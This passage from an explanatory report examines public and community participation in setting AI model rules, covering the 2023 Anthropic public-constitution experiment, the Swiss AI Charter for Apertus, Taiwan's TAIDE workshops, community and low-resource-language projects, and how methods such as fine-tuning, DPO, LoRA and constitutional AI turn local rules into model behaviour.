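The seeds seem to have made a material difference, since ten of the 21 reappear among the 75 principles, a few almost word for word. The researchers think this unlikely, given that there were 275 statements in the end. Anthropic's own constitution had inspired six of those ten seeds, so the researchers themselves introduced some of the overlap between the public's values and the company's. Participants did vote for these statements, and many would probably have thought of something similar. But if a town seeds a consultation with its existing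 policy, residents' endorsement is only limited evidence that they would have proposed that policy themselves.

The contentious seeds did much worse. The researchers had tagged eight as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list. Even "The AI should act in support of democracy" is missing. Two other seeds, one putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the two groups disagreed.

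Peter and Devlin argue that using votes to reduce participants' views to a single set of principles leaves little room for people who disagree. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as good news, and suggest it means public participation could transcend partisan divides. But the selection method guarantees a list with little disagreement, whatever the participants think. The votes on all 275 statements are better evidence, and most people agreed on those too, though many of the statements were about honesty and kindness, which few people oppose.

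For a civic model, the statements that fail to win agreement may be the more useful ones. If residents split over whether the assistant should mention a project's effect on rents, the town learns that it has a political question to settle. It could then hold a meeting about it or tell the model to present both positions. The 2023 procedure would drop the statement and leave the model's behaviour on that question to its existing training.

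Peter and Devlin also object that participants wrote principles without knowing what anyone would use the model for. The principle "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial" doesn't settle whether a town's assistant should count future tenants as a side in the dispute over the four-storey building. Huang and colleagues concede much of this. They did not show participants examples of a model's behaviour, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The list favours responses that are open and "without filter" and also ones that are the least toxic, but it has no rule for which takes priority.

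The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and a participant could reasonably have taken that to mean Claude. Anthropic later said that with its Claude 3 models it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, which matches Peter and Devlin's count. Since about half of the public's ideas were already in the company's constitution, adding only one is less dismissive than it sounds, but it still leaves out most of the new ideas.

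Anthropic has since replaced that constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. These reviewers may well have given more detailed advice than a thousand people voting on one-line statements, but nobody chose them to represent the public.

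A town that ran its own model could avoid this outcome by committing in advance to use whatever list its residents approve. The principles would still be vague, a problem that newer methods try to help with.

### Starting from conversations

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask people to use a model before saying what they want from it. Participants first learn about the setting where the model will work and practise labelling the values they see in its answers. The practice examples come from an unrelated setting to avoid suggesting values to participants. Participants then chat freely with the model, label its answers and group the labels. Finally, they meet to decide which qualities matter most for that use.

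The researchers piloted this with a history tutor and two groups, one of MIT students and one of professionals from India. The MIT students all labelled the same answer about Thanksgiving. Some called it "factual" or "dry", while others called it "incomplete" or "racially biased".

Both groups also used the word "bias" often but meant different things by it. The Indian group was mostly concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group with race and cultural framing. A Polis vote would probably have hidden this difference, because "The AI should be unbiased" would pass easily in either group. A very similar statement did pass in the American experiment.

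CALMA is much less developed than the 2023 experiment. The main text doesn't give the number of participants, and Soni and colleagues did not try to make the groups representative. Nobody trained a model on the results. The method produces a list of qualities for judging a model, such as whether it gives sources, but no rules for how much of each quality the model should have.

Writing rules with the public also takes time. Early participants produced labels like "summary" and "introduction" until the researchers improved the training. Soni and colleagues also warn that group discussions can reproduce power differences between participants, and suggest smaller sessions for people who might otherwise go unheard.

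Projects that give people time to talk tend to be small. Those that Peter and Devlin review range from 44 people in focus groups to about 15,000 survey respondents in five countries.

### Starting from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tries to get some of the same detail without the meetings. Companies already collect large numbers of judgements in which a person compares two answers and picks the better one. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to infer possible principles behind those choices, but a choice can have many explanations. In one example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what that means. The person preferred the longer answer, which might suggest a principle about detail. Their written reason was that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive,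 especially in asking for the question "in English".

Bell and colleagues use the written reasons instead of guessing them, and add responses from a survey that asked people in general terms what principles AI should follow. A language model turns both sources into short principles, software groups similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. The method then scores the summaries and keeps the best. For the test, they kept ten principles, five from each source.

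The second source is there because people rarely mention a danger they haven't run into. If a model already refuses to give dangerous advice, nobody chatting with it will complain about it, so a list drawn only from conversations would leave the subject out. CALMA has the same weakness. A town that asked residents to try its assistant for a week would learn a lot about tone and missing sources, but probably nothing about how the assistant should respond when someone says their landlord beat them.

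The researchers recruited 101 people online. Fifty-one of them compared the new list with one produced by the older method. Forty-one of these (80%) preferred the new list for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

This is weaker evidence for using reasons than it looks, because most of the new list's advantage may come from adding the survey. The older method's list is almost entirely about style, with principles like "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". The new list includes avoiding harmful information and acting without bias. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list, and those themes were far more common in the survey than in the written reasons. Comparing two lists that both included the survey would show whether the reasons help.

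The other 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, and the new list lost its advantage. On almost every measure the difference was not significant, and the older list's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. People seem to judge a list partly by what it covers as a whole, which they can't see when they vote on single statements.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, on each list. The two versions scored almost the same on the bias benchmark that Huang and colleagues used (0.063 and 0.061 on the ambiguous questions). The researchers then gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They judged that 37% of the answers from the version trained on the older list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% from the other. Because models trained on quite different constitutions can behave very differently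 despite similar bias scores, a town shouldn't rely on a standard benchmark to tell whether its rules are working.

Automated summaries also leave people less involved in the decision. The people whose comments went into the new list never saw or approved the resulting principles. Bell and colleagues say their method produces only candidate principles, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them. The 2023 experiment lacked this step too, since participants voted on single statements and the researchers then merged and reworded them. A town could add the step with little extra work by sending residents the finished list, with a few sample answers from a model that follows it, and holding one more vote.

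## What happened when communities tried this with open models?

The 2023 experiment put the American public's rules into a closed model that Anthropic owned. Other projects have tried to give communities more control over a model's rules or over the model itself. These projects differed widely in what they changed, and some have trained no model at all.

| Project | Who took part | Who decided | What changed in the model | What the project measured | Use |
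|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Models | Journalists, influencers and former prisoners | Each group voted on its rules | Instructions and self-checks, no weights | Whether each group finished its rules | Low |
| Swiss AI Charter, for Apertus | 163 residents in a survey | The developers | Weights | Approval of the Charter's text | Four million downloads |
| Taipei and Tainan workshops, for Taiwan's TAIDE model | 95 people, mostly volunteers | A government research project | Weights, but the workshops' effect is unclear | Performance on language tasks | Farming, banking, language learning |
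| jdd-kami, a model on a small computer | Two people | The same two people | Weights, according to one of them | No evaluation reported | Its two makers |
| Vavanagi, for the Hula language | 77 translators, 4 reviewers | The Hula community | Nothing yet | The translations collected | No model yet |

### Community Models

CIP developed Community Models to let any group do what the American public had done in 2023, and reports on three groups that tried it. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that could explain it in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted the model to warn about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence, and to suggest local solutions before outside ones. Members of the Second Life Project wanted somewhere to ask questions that could get them into trouble elsewhere. For instance, therapists who work for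 parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear.

Members of each group had the main say over the rules because they proposed the principles and voted on them in Polis. The group-aware consensus score removed any principle that one faction strongly opposed.

CIP did not retrain a model on the results. It shaped the answers at inference time, in four steps. Suppose a Second Life member asks what to do after missing a curfew:

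1. The model analyses the question against the constitution and picks out the principle about putting legal counsel first.
2. It drafts an answer, perhaps telling him to ring his parole officer and explain.
3. It evaluates the draft against the constitution and should notice that the draft puts the officer ahead of a lawyer.
4. It revises the answer to suggest calling a lawyer first, and only then shows it to him.

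If he put the question to the same model through a different app, the group's constitution would have no effect on the answer.

All three groups finished a constitution and launched a chatbot, but their members often didn't use it much afterwards. CIP gives no usage figures but offers several explanations. Most people use AI alone, for their own tasks, and can already get what they need by prompting a commercial chatbot. The groups also found it easy to agree on values like "be fair" and much harder to say what existing models were getting wrong. Research on technology adoption has found that people take up a tool mainly because they think it will be useful, and a democratic process doesn't by itself make a chatbot more useful.

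This is plausible, but CIP doesn't report any comparison between the groups' chatbots and ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether people passed up a better tool or correctly noticed that it wasn't better. The Second Life members may also have stayed away because their chatbot is on CIP's website. Somebody who worries about what a therapist will pass on might have the same worry about what they type into a site that other people run.

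CIP recommends that future groups start from concrete failures, such as questions that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for them, and show the two models' answers side by side. It also suggests moving from personal assistants to systems that people can't opt out of, such as a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's triage software or a court's case-management tools. CIP says that collective governance was most useful for such systems "in our experiments", but the three trials it describes all produced personal chatbots. The advice is a sensible inference from what went wrong, but it still needs to be tested.

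These models are evidently easy to make. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists more than twenty, including one credited to the American public from the 2023 experiment and others based on quotes from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch. The Lynch model is on its fifth version, the Second Life model is on its third, and the Sri Lankan and Nigerian models are on their second.

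### The Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, trained its weights on a written set of principles. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that they wanted the model to handle moral and political questions in line with Swiss values, which existing training data did not reflect.

Apertus's developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter themselves, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Its eleven articles, divided into 68 numbered clauses, cover response quality, reasoning, respectful communication, preventing harm, value conflicts, professional boundaries, collective decisions, personal autonomy, the long term, human control and honesty about being an AI. For controversial questions, the developers trained Apertus towards answers that another AI model rated closest to the Charter.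 Schlag (2026), one of the project's leads, describes this as training "without direct human feedback". The public took part only through a survey about the finished text.

The survey's 163 Swiss residents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and from a laboratory at the university ETH Zurich. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not describe the sample as representative. They counted only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Each person read all eleven articles and chose how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always" to "definitely not".

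The reported average agreement was 97.3%. The lowest figure, 92.6%, was for the article that stops the model from giving licensed advice on subjects such as medicine and law. These percentages exclude people who answered "neutral" or "unsure". When they are included, average agreement drops to 90.8%, and the article on long-term thinking has the lowest agreement, at 86.0%.

The published numbers also have minor problems. The eleven agreement rates average 96.4%, not 97.3%. Several answers have a share of 0.5%, which is impossible with 163 respondents, since even one person would be 0.6%. Neither problem changes the overall result that respondents liked the Charter.

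Their agreement is not surprising, because the first article asks for helpful, accurate and clear responses, and hardly anyone wants the opposite. Each article also combines three to nine clauses, so respondents had no way to object to just one. Nobody gave them another charter for comparison.

Bell and colleagues found that people clearly preferred one list of principles to another, but this preference largely disappeared when people rated the principles one at a time. The Swiss survey asked only about single articles, so it seems poorly suited to telling a good list from a mediocre one.

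Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the results "give us confidence that the Swiss AI Charter captures shared Swiss values". The survey can't show that these values are distinctively Swiss, because nobody asked people in other places about the same articles. People in Austria or Texas would probably have approved of most of them too.

A second task in the survey is more informative because respondents had to rank the articles by importance. Sound reasoning and verified facts came first by a wide margin, and human control and preventing harm also ranked well. Collective decision-making, long-term thinking and resolving value conflicts ranked relatively low. Those three contain much of what is distinctive about the Charter and much of what a town would need in a political dispute.

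But they don't settle such a dispute. On the four-storey building, the article on collective decisions directs the model to prefer local solutions and careful steps over abrupt changes, which seems to support the neighbours. The article on the long term rejects solutions that only move a problem elsewhere, which favours the developer if blocking the building would push renters into the next town. The article on value conflicts requires the model to be open about this trade-off and choose the "least invasive" option, but doesn't specify for whom. A resident could therefore approve all three articles without knowing what the model will say about the building.

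Respondents could not change a word of the text either, so the survey ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The developers say they plan to open the Charter to wider participation. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at one of the two universities behind Apertus, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland to deliberate about AI for four days. A similar group could work through cases such as the zoning dispute and rewrite the clauses that led to bad answers.

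A charter of local values does not give a model local knowledge. On the developers' own test of knowledge about Switzerland, taken before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model scored 60.2%, while Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 72.7%. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) also found, across six linguistic and cultural settings, that a model's local origin alone did not guarantee a good understanding of the country.

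Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, and people found some real-world uses for it, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Some early users called it "unusable", and Ibrahim reports that version 1.5 is closing the gap with rivals but remains weak on key tasks. The download figure doesn't show how many people use the model or whether the Charter influenced their choice.

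### Taipei and Tainan

Taiwan may have come closer to letting residents write the rules a model is trained to follow. According to Tang, then the digital minister, assemblies in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 "produced different constitutions (model specs) city by city". Before the assemblies met, Tang planned to use their results to train an adapter for an existing model and test whether it followed their norms. If this happened as described, it would be the best precedent so far for a town that wants to fine-tune a model on its residents' rules.

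The official records support part of the story. The Ministry of Digital Affairs held one-day workshops on 26 August and 2 September 2023, and 95 people attended. Its *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* explains that most had contributed to the ministry's online Ideathon and volunteered to come, and the rest were invited experts. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, and over 87% were under 50. Before the workshops, another 403 people used Polis to vote on statements about AI, and the organisers used the results to choose six topics, including regulation, copyright and education.

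At each workshop, participants watched a short play about AI at work and at school, then split up among six tables. They discussed AI's benefits and risks in the first round and what the government should do about them in the second.

The ministry published two lists of conclusions but did not label them by city. One favours official guidance, voluntary review committees within industry and regular public hearings. Most groups behind it saw no need for competitions to separate AI work from human work. The other calls for compulsory marking of AI-generated work, deeper government oversight and separate competition categories. So Tang seems to be right that the two cities wanted different things.

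But these are recommendations to a government, and few of them could guide how a chatbot answers a question. The closest to a rule for a model is that AI may act as a coach or even a judge as long as people keep some part in the decision. To turn the recommendations into a constitution, somebody had to decide what the participants' views on copyright or public hearings implied for a model's behaviour, and the published lists don't include that step.

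The model was to be TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' press release *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, Tang said the discussions would help adjust "the language model". In the ministry's meeting transcript *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang said the team was using workshop transcripts to "constitutionally align TAIDE". The following year, Tang said the assemblies had helped create constitutional documents for TAIDE's training and that people could already download the pilot model.

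But the National Science and Technology Council, not Tang's ministry, ran TAIDE. The council started the project in April 2023 and released the model commercially a year later, according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. The workshops could supply guidelines, but participants had no power over what the council's team did with them. The ministry acknowledges in its record that participants would find it hard even to follow what happened to their proposals.

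Domino Theory's *Is Sovereign AI Anti-Democratic or the Key to Securing Taiwan's Democracy?* reports that TAIDE's developers started from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and fine-tuned them on licensed Taiwanese data. For one Llama 3 version, they also used 128,000 example dialogues, some about "Taiwanese values", that earlier TAIDE models had generated, according to *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1*, a description by the hosting company Featherless. The workshops may have influenced those dialogues, but neither account links them to the workshops.

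That version scored 8.620 on the project's own test of translation, summarising and writing, just below GPT-3.5's 8.676. The test does not measure whether TAIDE follows either city's wishes. The developers could have checked this by comparing the model's answers, before and after training, to questions on which the two lists disagree.

A single national model can't follow both sets of rules where Taipei and Tainan disagree, so each city would need its own adapter or at least its own instructions. No separate Taipei or Tainan version seems to be public. The workshop material probably reached TAIDE's developers, since Tang described the work as under way at the time. There is much less evidence that the two cities ended up with two sets of model rules, or that either set changed how a model behaves.

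TAIDE's developers have demonstrated it in farming, banking and language teaching. Tang says the organisers of the 2024 assembly on scam advertisements used it to combine proposals from 44 online rooms.

### The kami

Tang has since moved from a national model towards much smaller ones. In *Civic AI*, Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, propose that communities run many small AI systems which they can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". They call such a system a kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. A school, a clinic and a union might each have one.

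In Tang's description, a kami runs on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM. Its memory, its identity and a record of its sources stay with the people it serves, who can replace the underlying model whenever they like. People who can't afford the laptop would use a model on a company's servers, under terms that forbid the company to keep their data. Some communities would therefore own a kami's memory without holding the model's weights. A contract would require the community to retire the kami once it was no longer needed.

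Tang and Green add six principles from the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other. Among other things, a community should notice who is affected, name who is accountable, let people contest the system's mistakes and be able to shut it down. Tang calls them a minimum standard for any AI system that serves a democratic community. But the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the framework as an invitation rather than a finished product, and sets no pass mark for any principle.

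The working example is jdd-kami, which Tang built with Tenzin Yangtso. Tang says they trained it on Tang's public writing, speeches and open-source contributions, then tuned it on private material such as sent emails, conversation logs and unfinished drafts. It runs on a computer that fits in hand luggage. During take-off on a flight from Taiwan to Oxford, with no internet connection, Tang asked it to write about democracy, and it produced an essay on listening.

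The flight showed that a personally tuned model can work offline on hardware its owners control. The essay was about listening, a constant subject in the speeches by Tang that the model was trained on. The model could therefore hardly have avoided the topic, though Tang also finds it significant. One reader complained that the essay was "almost impossible to read" and full of stock AI phrasing.

Tang also entered jdd-kami in two sessions on Habermolt, a platform where AI agents argue on behalf of the people who set them up. Tang reports that 85% of the participants agreed on aligning AI through democratic processes instead of fixed values. Because this result measures agreement among hundreds of agents, it provides little evidence about how good jdd-kami is or whether the people behind the agents would accept the outcome.

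Most of the difficult parts of the proposal arise because a town can't settle disagreements about its model as informally as two friends can. Tang's accounts of jdd-kami don't mention any test of its accuracy, appeal against its answers or community vote to switch it off. The kami is therefore still mostly a design, with a prototype that covers the hardware and the fine-tuning.

### Models for small languages

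Language groups usually have a more definite problem to solve, and speakers can tell fairly easily whether a new model works better than existing tools.

Researchers trained adapters for open-weight models to translate Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) describes their rule against scraping any Q'eqchi' text from the web. They used dictionaries compiled by the community and material that its members had explicitly allowed them to use for machine learning. They added artificial sentences, but warn that these can teach a model only the basic structure of the language and that the rest must come from authentic text. They chose adapters and consumer-grade hardware so that Q'eqchi' communities could run the resulting models independently. The community thus controlled its data, while the researchers designed the model. The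 community would govern the model too if it took over the adapters and decided when to change or withdraw them.

A project for Luganda, a major language of Uganda, trained a small model from scratch. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy on concord, the system by which Luganda words must agree with the class of the noun they go with. Without the first stage of training, accuracy fell to 48.2%. The model also scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of how closely its answers overlap with reference answers. That is suspiciously high for a chatbot, because most questions can be answered well in many ways. The test questions may have been very similar to the training examples. If so, the model could do much worse on questions it hadn't seen before. Ratings from Luganda speakers on new questions would help settle this.

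The Hula community of Papua New Guinea, whose language has about 10,000 speakers, has the most control of any group here, though it hasn't trained a model yet. Members of a WhatsApp group were discussing whether AI could speed up Bible translation, and one of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a platform for collecting translations. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) reports that 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 English-Hula sentence pairs. Reviewers approved 91% of the translations on the first attempt.

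Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale of community involvement that is more specific than Arnstein's ladder. It rates a project by who started it, who designed it, who runs it from day to day and who governs its data. At level 1, outsiders consult the community but do the work themselves. At level 5, the community does all four. The team puts Vavanagi at level 5 and most of the comparable projects it reviewed at levels 2 to 4. The team is rating its own project, but the details support the rating. The administrators of the WhatsApp group became the reviewers, and the community decides what happens to the translations. The community doesn't control the hardware, because the database is in a commercial cloud service, but the technology has cost less than $20 in total.

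The project also found people to do the work. Translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a later batch of 1,500 in three days. This fits CIP's advice to start from a concrete need, though money may have helped. Members who live in cities, and often use Hula less, pay into a prize pool for translators in the village, at a rate of 0.10 kina per sentence. The total for the whole collection would be about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars.

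Keeping people involved for years may be harder. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), a review of the past decade's work, finds that projects have struggled to keep large numbers of speakers participating. Researchers have often asked communities for a lot of work while offering little money, recognition or say over the finished model. Some groups have responded with licences that keep language data under their own control, such as the one associated with the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media.

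The Hula community plans to train a translation model next, then a speech recognition model, so that people can use a voice translator at the market. By Data & Society's figures, the community has less than half the sentence pairs that Google's platform needs for a meaningful improvement, so the first version may be rough.

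## How are local rules and knowledge put into a model?

Somebody has to train a model on the Hula community's 12,124 sentence pairs before they can be used for translation. Training is also needed before a model can apply a list of rules that a town's residents approved, or draw on questions its planners have answered. The full process has five steps: collecting examples or judgements, training on example answers, training on preferences, testing and deployment. Many projects skip at least one.

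### From examples to a working model

Suppose the town wants its assistant to answer zoning questions the way its planners would. It first collects a couple of thousand questions with answers the planners approve. The questions have to resemble what people will ask. IrregularChat, an online community interested in cybersecurity, drones and radio, found this out in 2026 after fine-tuning Google's Gemma 4 on 3,970 examples drawn from its wiki, documents and discussions. Members noticed that the fine-tuned model answered questions about their field no better than the original. About 60% of the examples asked for a summary of a named article, and another 29% asked what a named document said. Only 2.7% were ordinary questions of the form "What is X?".

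The next step is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. The model reads a question and predicts the approved answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software measures the error on each token as a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In "a limit of two storeys", the loss for "two" is 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% probability, and 0.1 if the model gave it 90%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this for every example.

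Normally only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. IrregularChat's first script also counted the question and an instruction of about 350 characters before every example, so the model was partly trained to reproduce text that no user needed. The organisers blame this bug and the unnatural questions, among other things. The questions were probably the bigger problem, because a model quickly learns to repeat a fixed instruction, which then has little further effect.

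Example answers work well if someone can write good ones. For tasks such as describing both sides of a dispute fairly, people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a model, so developers use collected preferences instead.

The older way to train on preferences is to build a separate reward model that predicts people's choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards. A simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), works from the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it calculates

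margin = [ln p(A) − ln p₀(A)] − [ln p(B) − ln p₀(B)]

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. Training widens the margin, so A becomes more likely relative to B than before. The comparison with the frozen copy helps keep the model from drifting far from its starting point.

The town needs to test the model on questions kept out of the training data. Planners or residents should mark the answers without knowing which model produced them, and one of the models should be the original, given a good prompt and the same documents. A falling training loss can't replace these tests, since IrregularChat's fell from 77 to under 9 and members still saw no improvement. The organisers have since written 25 test questions worded as members would ask them, such as "What's a good first step if I think my phone is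 compromised?". The town should also repeat its safety tests, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

### What an adapter changes

Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The smaller Apertus model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a matrix that turns one such list into another has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to make an adapter, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

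new matrix = W + BA

If the adapter has rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in W. A condenses the incoming list to 16 numbers, and B expands those back to 4,096. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

The rank limits how complicated the change can be. A rank of 16 allows 16 directions of change per matrix, which is probably plenty for teaching a model to cite section numbers and stay neutral but may be too few for storing a whole municipal code. IrregularChat used rank 32 throughout a model of about 31 billion weights, which meant training 267 million weights, or 0.85% of the total. Training took 94 minutes on two data-centre chips and produced a 1 GB adapter for a 59 GB model. The organisers now think rank 32 was enough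 to change the model's tone but too low to teach it the community's knowledge, and have raised the rank to 128.

An adapter can hold some facts, as Pon (2024) showed in *Addressing Data Sovereignty and Empowering Users*, a public-health thesis. Pon trained adapters for two models, now several generations old, on text from Disabled American Veterans, a US veterans' organisation. The smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, answered 20 of 46 questions correctly without its adapter and 36 with it. The larger model, which has 13 billion, improved from 35 to 40, which could easily be chance.

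The training schedules may explain part of the difference between these two projects. Pon's 7-billion-parameter model went through its training text about 430 times, while IrregularChat's went through its examples three times. Pon also took the test questions directly from the training text and deliberately chose slightly overfitted adapters, which had begun to memorise that text. This shows that an adapter can memorise an organisation's material, but residents will word their questions differently from the training text.

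To deploy the result, the town can add BA into W permanently, which leaves the model the same size as before, or keep the adapter as a separate file. A separate file is easy to withdraw, replace or share with another town. The town also needs to record exactly which base model it used, because an adapter is a set of corrections to one particular W and would be of little use added to another.

### From a constitution to a training signal

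A rule such as "describe each side fairly" contains neither example answers nor comparisons. Constitutional AI uses a language model to produce both.

In the first stage, critique and revision, the model drafts an answer to a difficult question, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. It may repeat this several times. Developers then fine-tune the model on the question and the final version, leaving out the drafts and criticisms. CIP's Community Models go through similar steps every time someone asks a question. In this method, the revision happens before launch and the fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model should give the better answer straight away, even without the constitution in its prompt.

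In the second stage, the model writes several answers to each question, and a judge model with the constitution in its prompt chooses between them or scores them. These judgements replace people's judgements in preference training.

Apertus relied mainly on a judge. Only 226 of its roughly 4.2 million supervised examples were about the Swiss AI Charter. For preference training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues did the following:

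1. They used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to pick out prompts whose answers depend on a person's ideology. With prompts from two other collections, this came to 72,698 controversial prompts. For the other 380,537, an existing reward model scored the answers on general quality.
2. They had five Llama and Qwen models, including Qwen3-32B, answer the controversial prompts. The models played various invented people as well as a character based on the Charter. Apertus contributed ten answers of its own to each prompt.
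3. They gave Qwen3-32B the full Charter, a question and one answer, and told it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining. If it put a 60% probability on 7 and 40% on 8, the score was 7.4. Qwen3-32B then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs.
4. They ranked each answer against Apertus's own ten. An answer that matched or beat seven of them got 0.7. Training then made high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely, using a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization.

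The values of the judge model, Qwen3-32B, enter at the third step. For example, it has to decide whether the Charter's "least invasive" option favours the neighbours or the developer of the four-storey building. It outputs no reasons, so nobody can tell which interpretation it used. That interpretation then shapes Apertus through tens of thousands of prompts, and the Swiss residents who approved the Charter had no say in it.

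Qwen3-32B also influenced which questions reached this stage. The best version of the sorting test agreed with human labels 73% of the time, which is better than it sounds because the people were unanimous on only 52% of the items. Still, if the judge classifies a question about parking minimums as purely technical, the Charter is not used to score the answers.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the scoring by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in steps, then checking whether the scores fell too. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge notices bad answers, at least ones it wrote itself, but poor evidence that it interprets the Charter as Swiss people would. A town could check whether the judge interprets local rules as residents do by asking residents to score two hundred answers about local disputes and comparing their scores with the judge's. Where the scores differ, the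 town could make the rule more specific or train on the residents' scores instead.

### Learning from what a community already accepts

Constitutional training requires a community to put its norms into words. Gerard and Volkova (2026) point out in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* that many online communities have no institution to do this, and that asking members of an eating-disorder support group to rate sample answers could harm them. Their method infers a community's preferences from the replies its members upvote, respond to or leave in place.

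The first step is to turn every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar old posts and collects the replies the community accepted. It then gives each candidate reply x a density score:

density(x) = average of K(x, xⱼ) over the accepted replies xⱼ

K is large when two replies are close together and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. A candidate therefore scores well if the community has accepted many similar replies in similar situations. The method labels the higher-scoring of two candidates "preferred" and the other "rejected", so nobody has to compare answers by hand. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

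Gerard and Volkova first tested the score on seven Reddit communities where votes show which of two replies people preferred. The score picked the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on people's recorded preferences. It nearly matched the trained model in the history community (72% against 74%) but was much less accurate in one of the cooking communities (57% against 72%). It needed little data, reaching 95% of its best accuracy with 50 to 1,450 pairs of replies, and it worked better on pairs where voters clearly agreed.

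They then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, for eating-disorder communities on three platforms and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. They used three language models as judges, after checking them against human experts on 200 examples.

| Compared with | How often the judges preferred the new method |
|---|---|
| The original model | 72–81% |
| The model with community examples in its prompt | 60–66% |
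| Ordinary fine-tuning on the community's text | 54–58% |

For one community, the paper gives the last comparison as 58.8% in its text but 53.8% in its table. The small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning suggests that most of the benefit came from simply training on the community's writing, and that the density score added a little more.

The judges assessed replies for relevance and authenticity, which includes whether a reply has the community's usual tone. In an eating-disorder forum, a reply could do well on both and still encourage someone to skip meals. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method copies harmful norms along with good ones, ignores people who left or never posted, and can be manipulated through coordinated voting. They recommend treating it as a research instrument unless there is proper governance and consent, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities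 still need explicit human judgements. A town arguing about a building usually has all three of these traits. If homeowners write most of the comments, the densest region will be their opinions.

A related experiment examined what a model learns from a community besides facts. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) used instructions for some models and fine-tuning for others to make them respond like Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers, or like American conservatives or liberals on Twitter. They then suppressed the parts of each model most associated with a particular event, such as the Bucha massacre, and showed the model anonymised descriptions of that event.

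Researchers sorted the models' responses by how they dealt with uncertainty, for example by disputing the report, proposing another cause or demanding evidence. They then compared the mix of responses with the real community's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Models matched to the right community stayed close to it even without the facts, while models with no community, or the wrong one, differed by 0.30 to 0.44. The matched models also answered more consistently when asked the same question five times.

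Instructions also came close to matching the real community, so a group may not need fine-tuning to get a model to take its point of view. But the instruction told the model which side to be on, and the internet is full of military bloggers' opinions, while a base model has probably never read anything from a small town's planning board. The result also suggests that a model trained on comments from residents who distrust developers might cast doubt on the next developer's traffic study before anyone has read it. Deleting the old disputes from the model's documents wouldn't fix that, because the suspicion would be in the weights.

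### Rewarding text that both sides rate well

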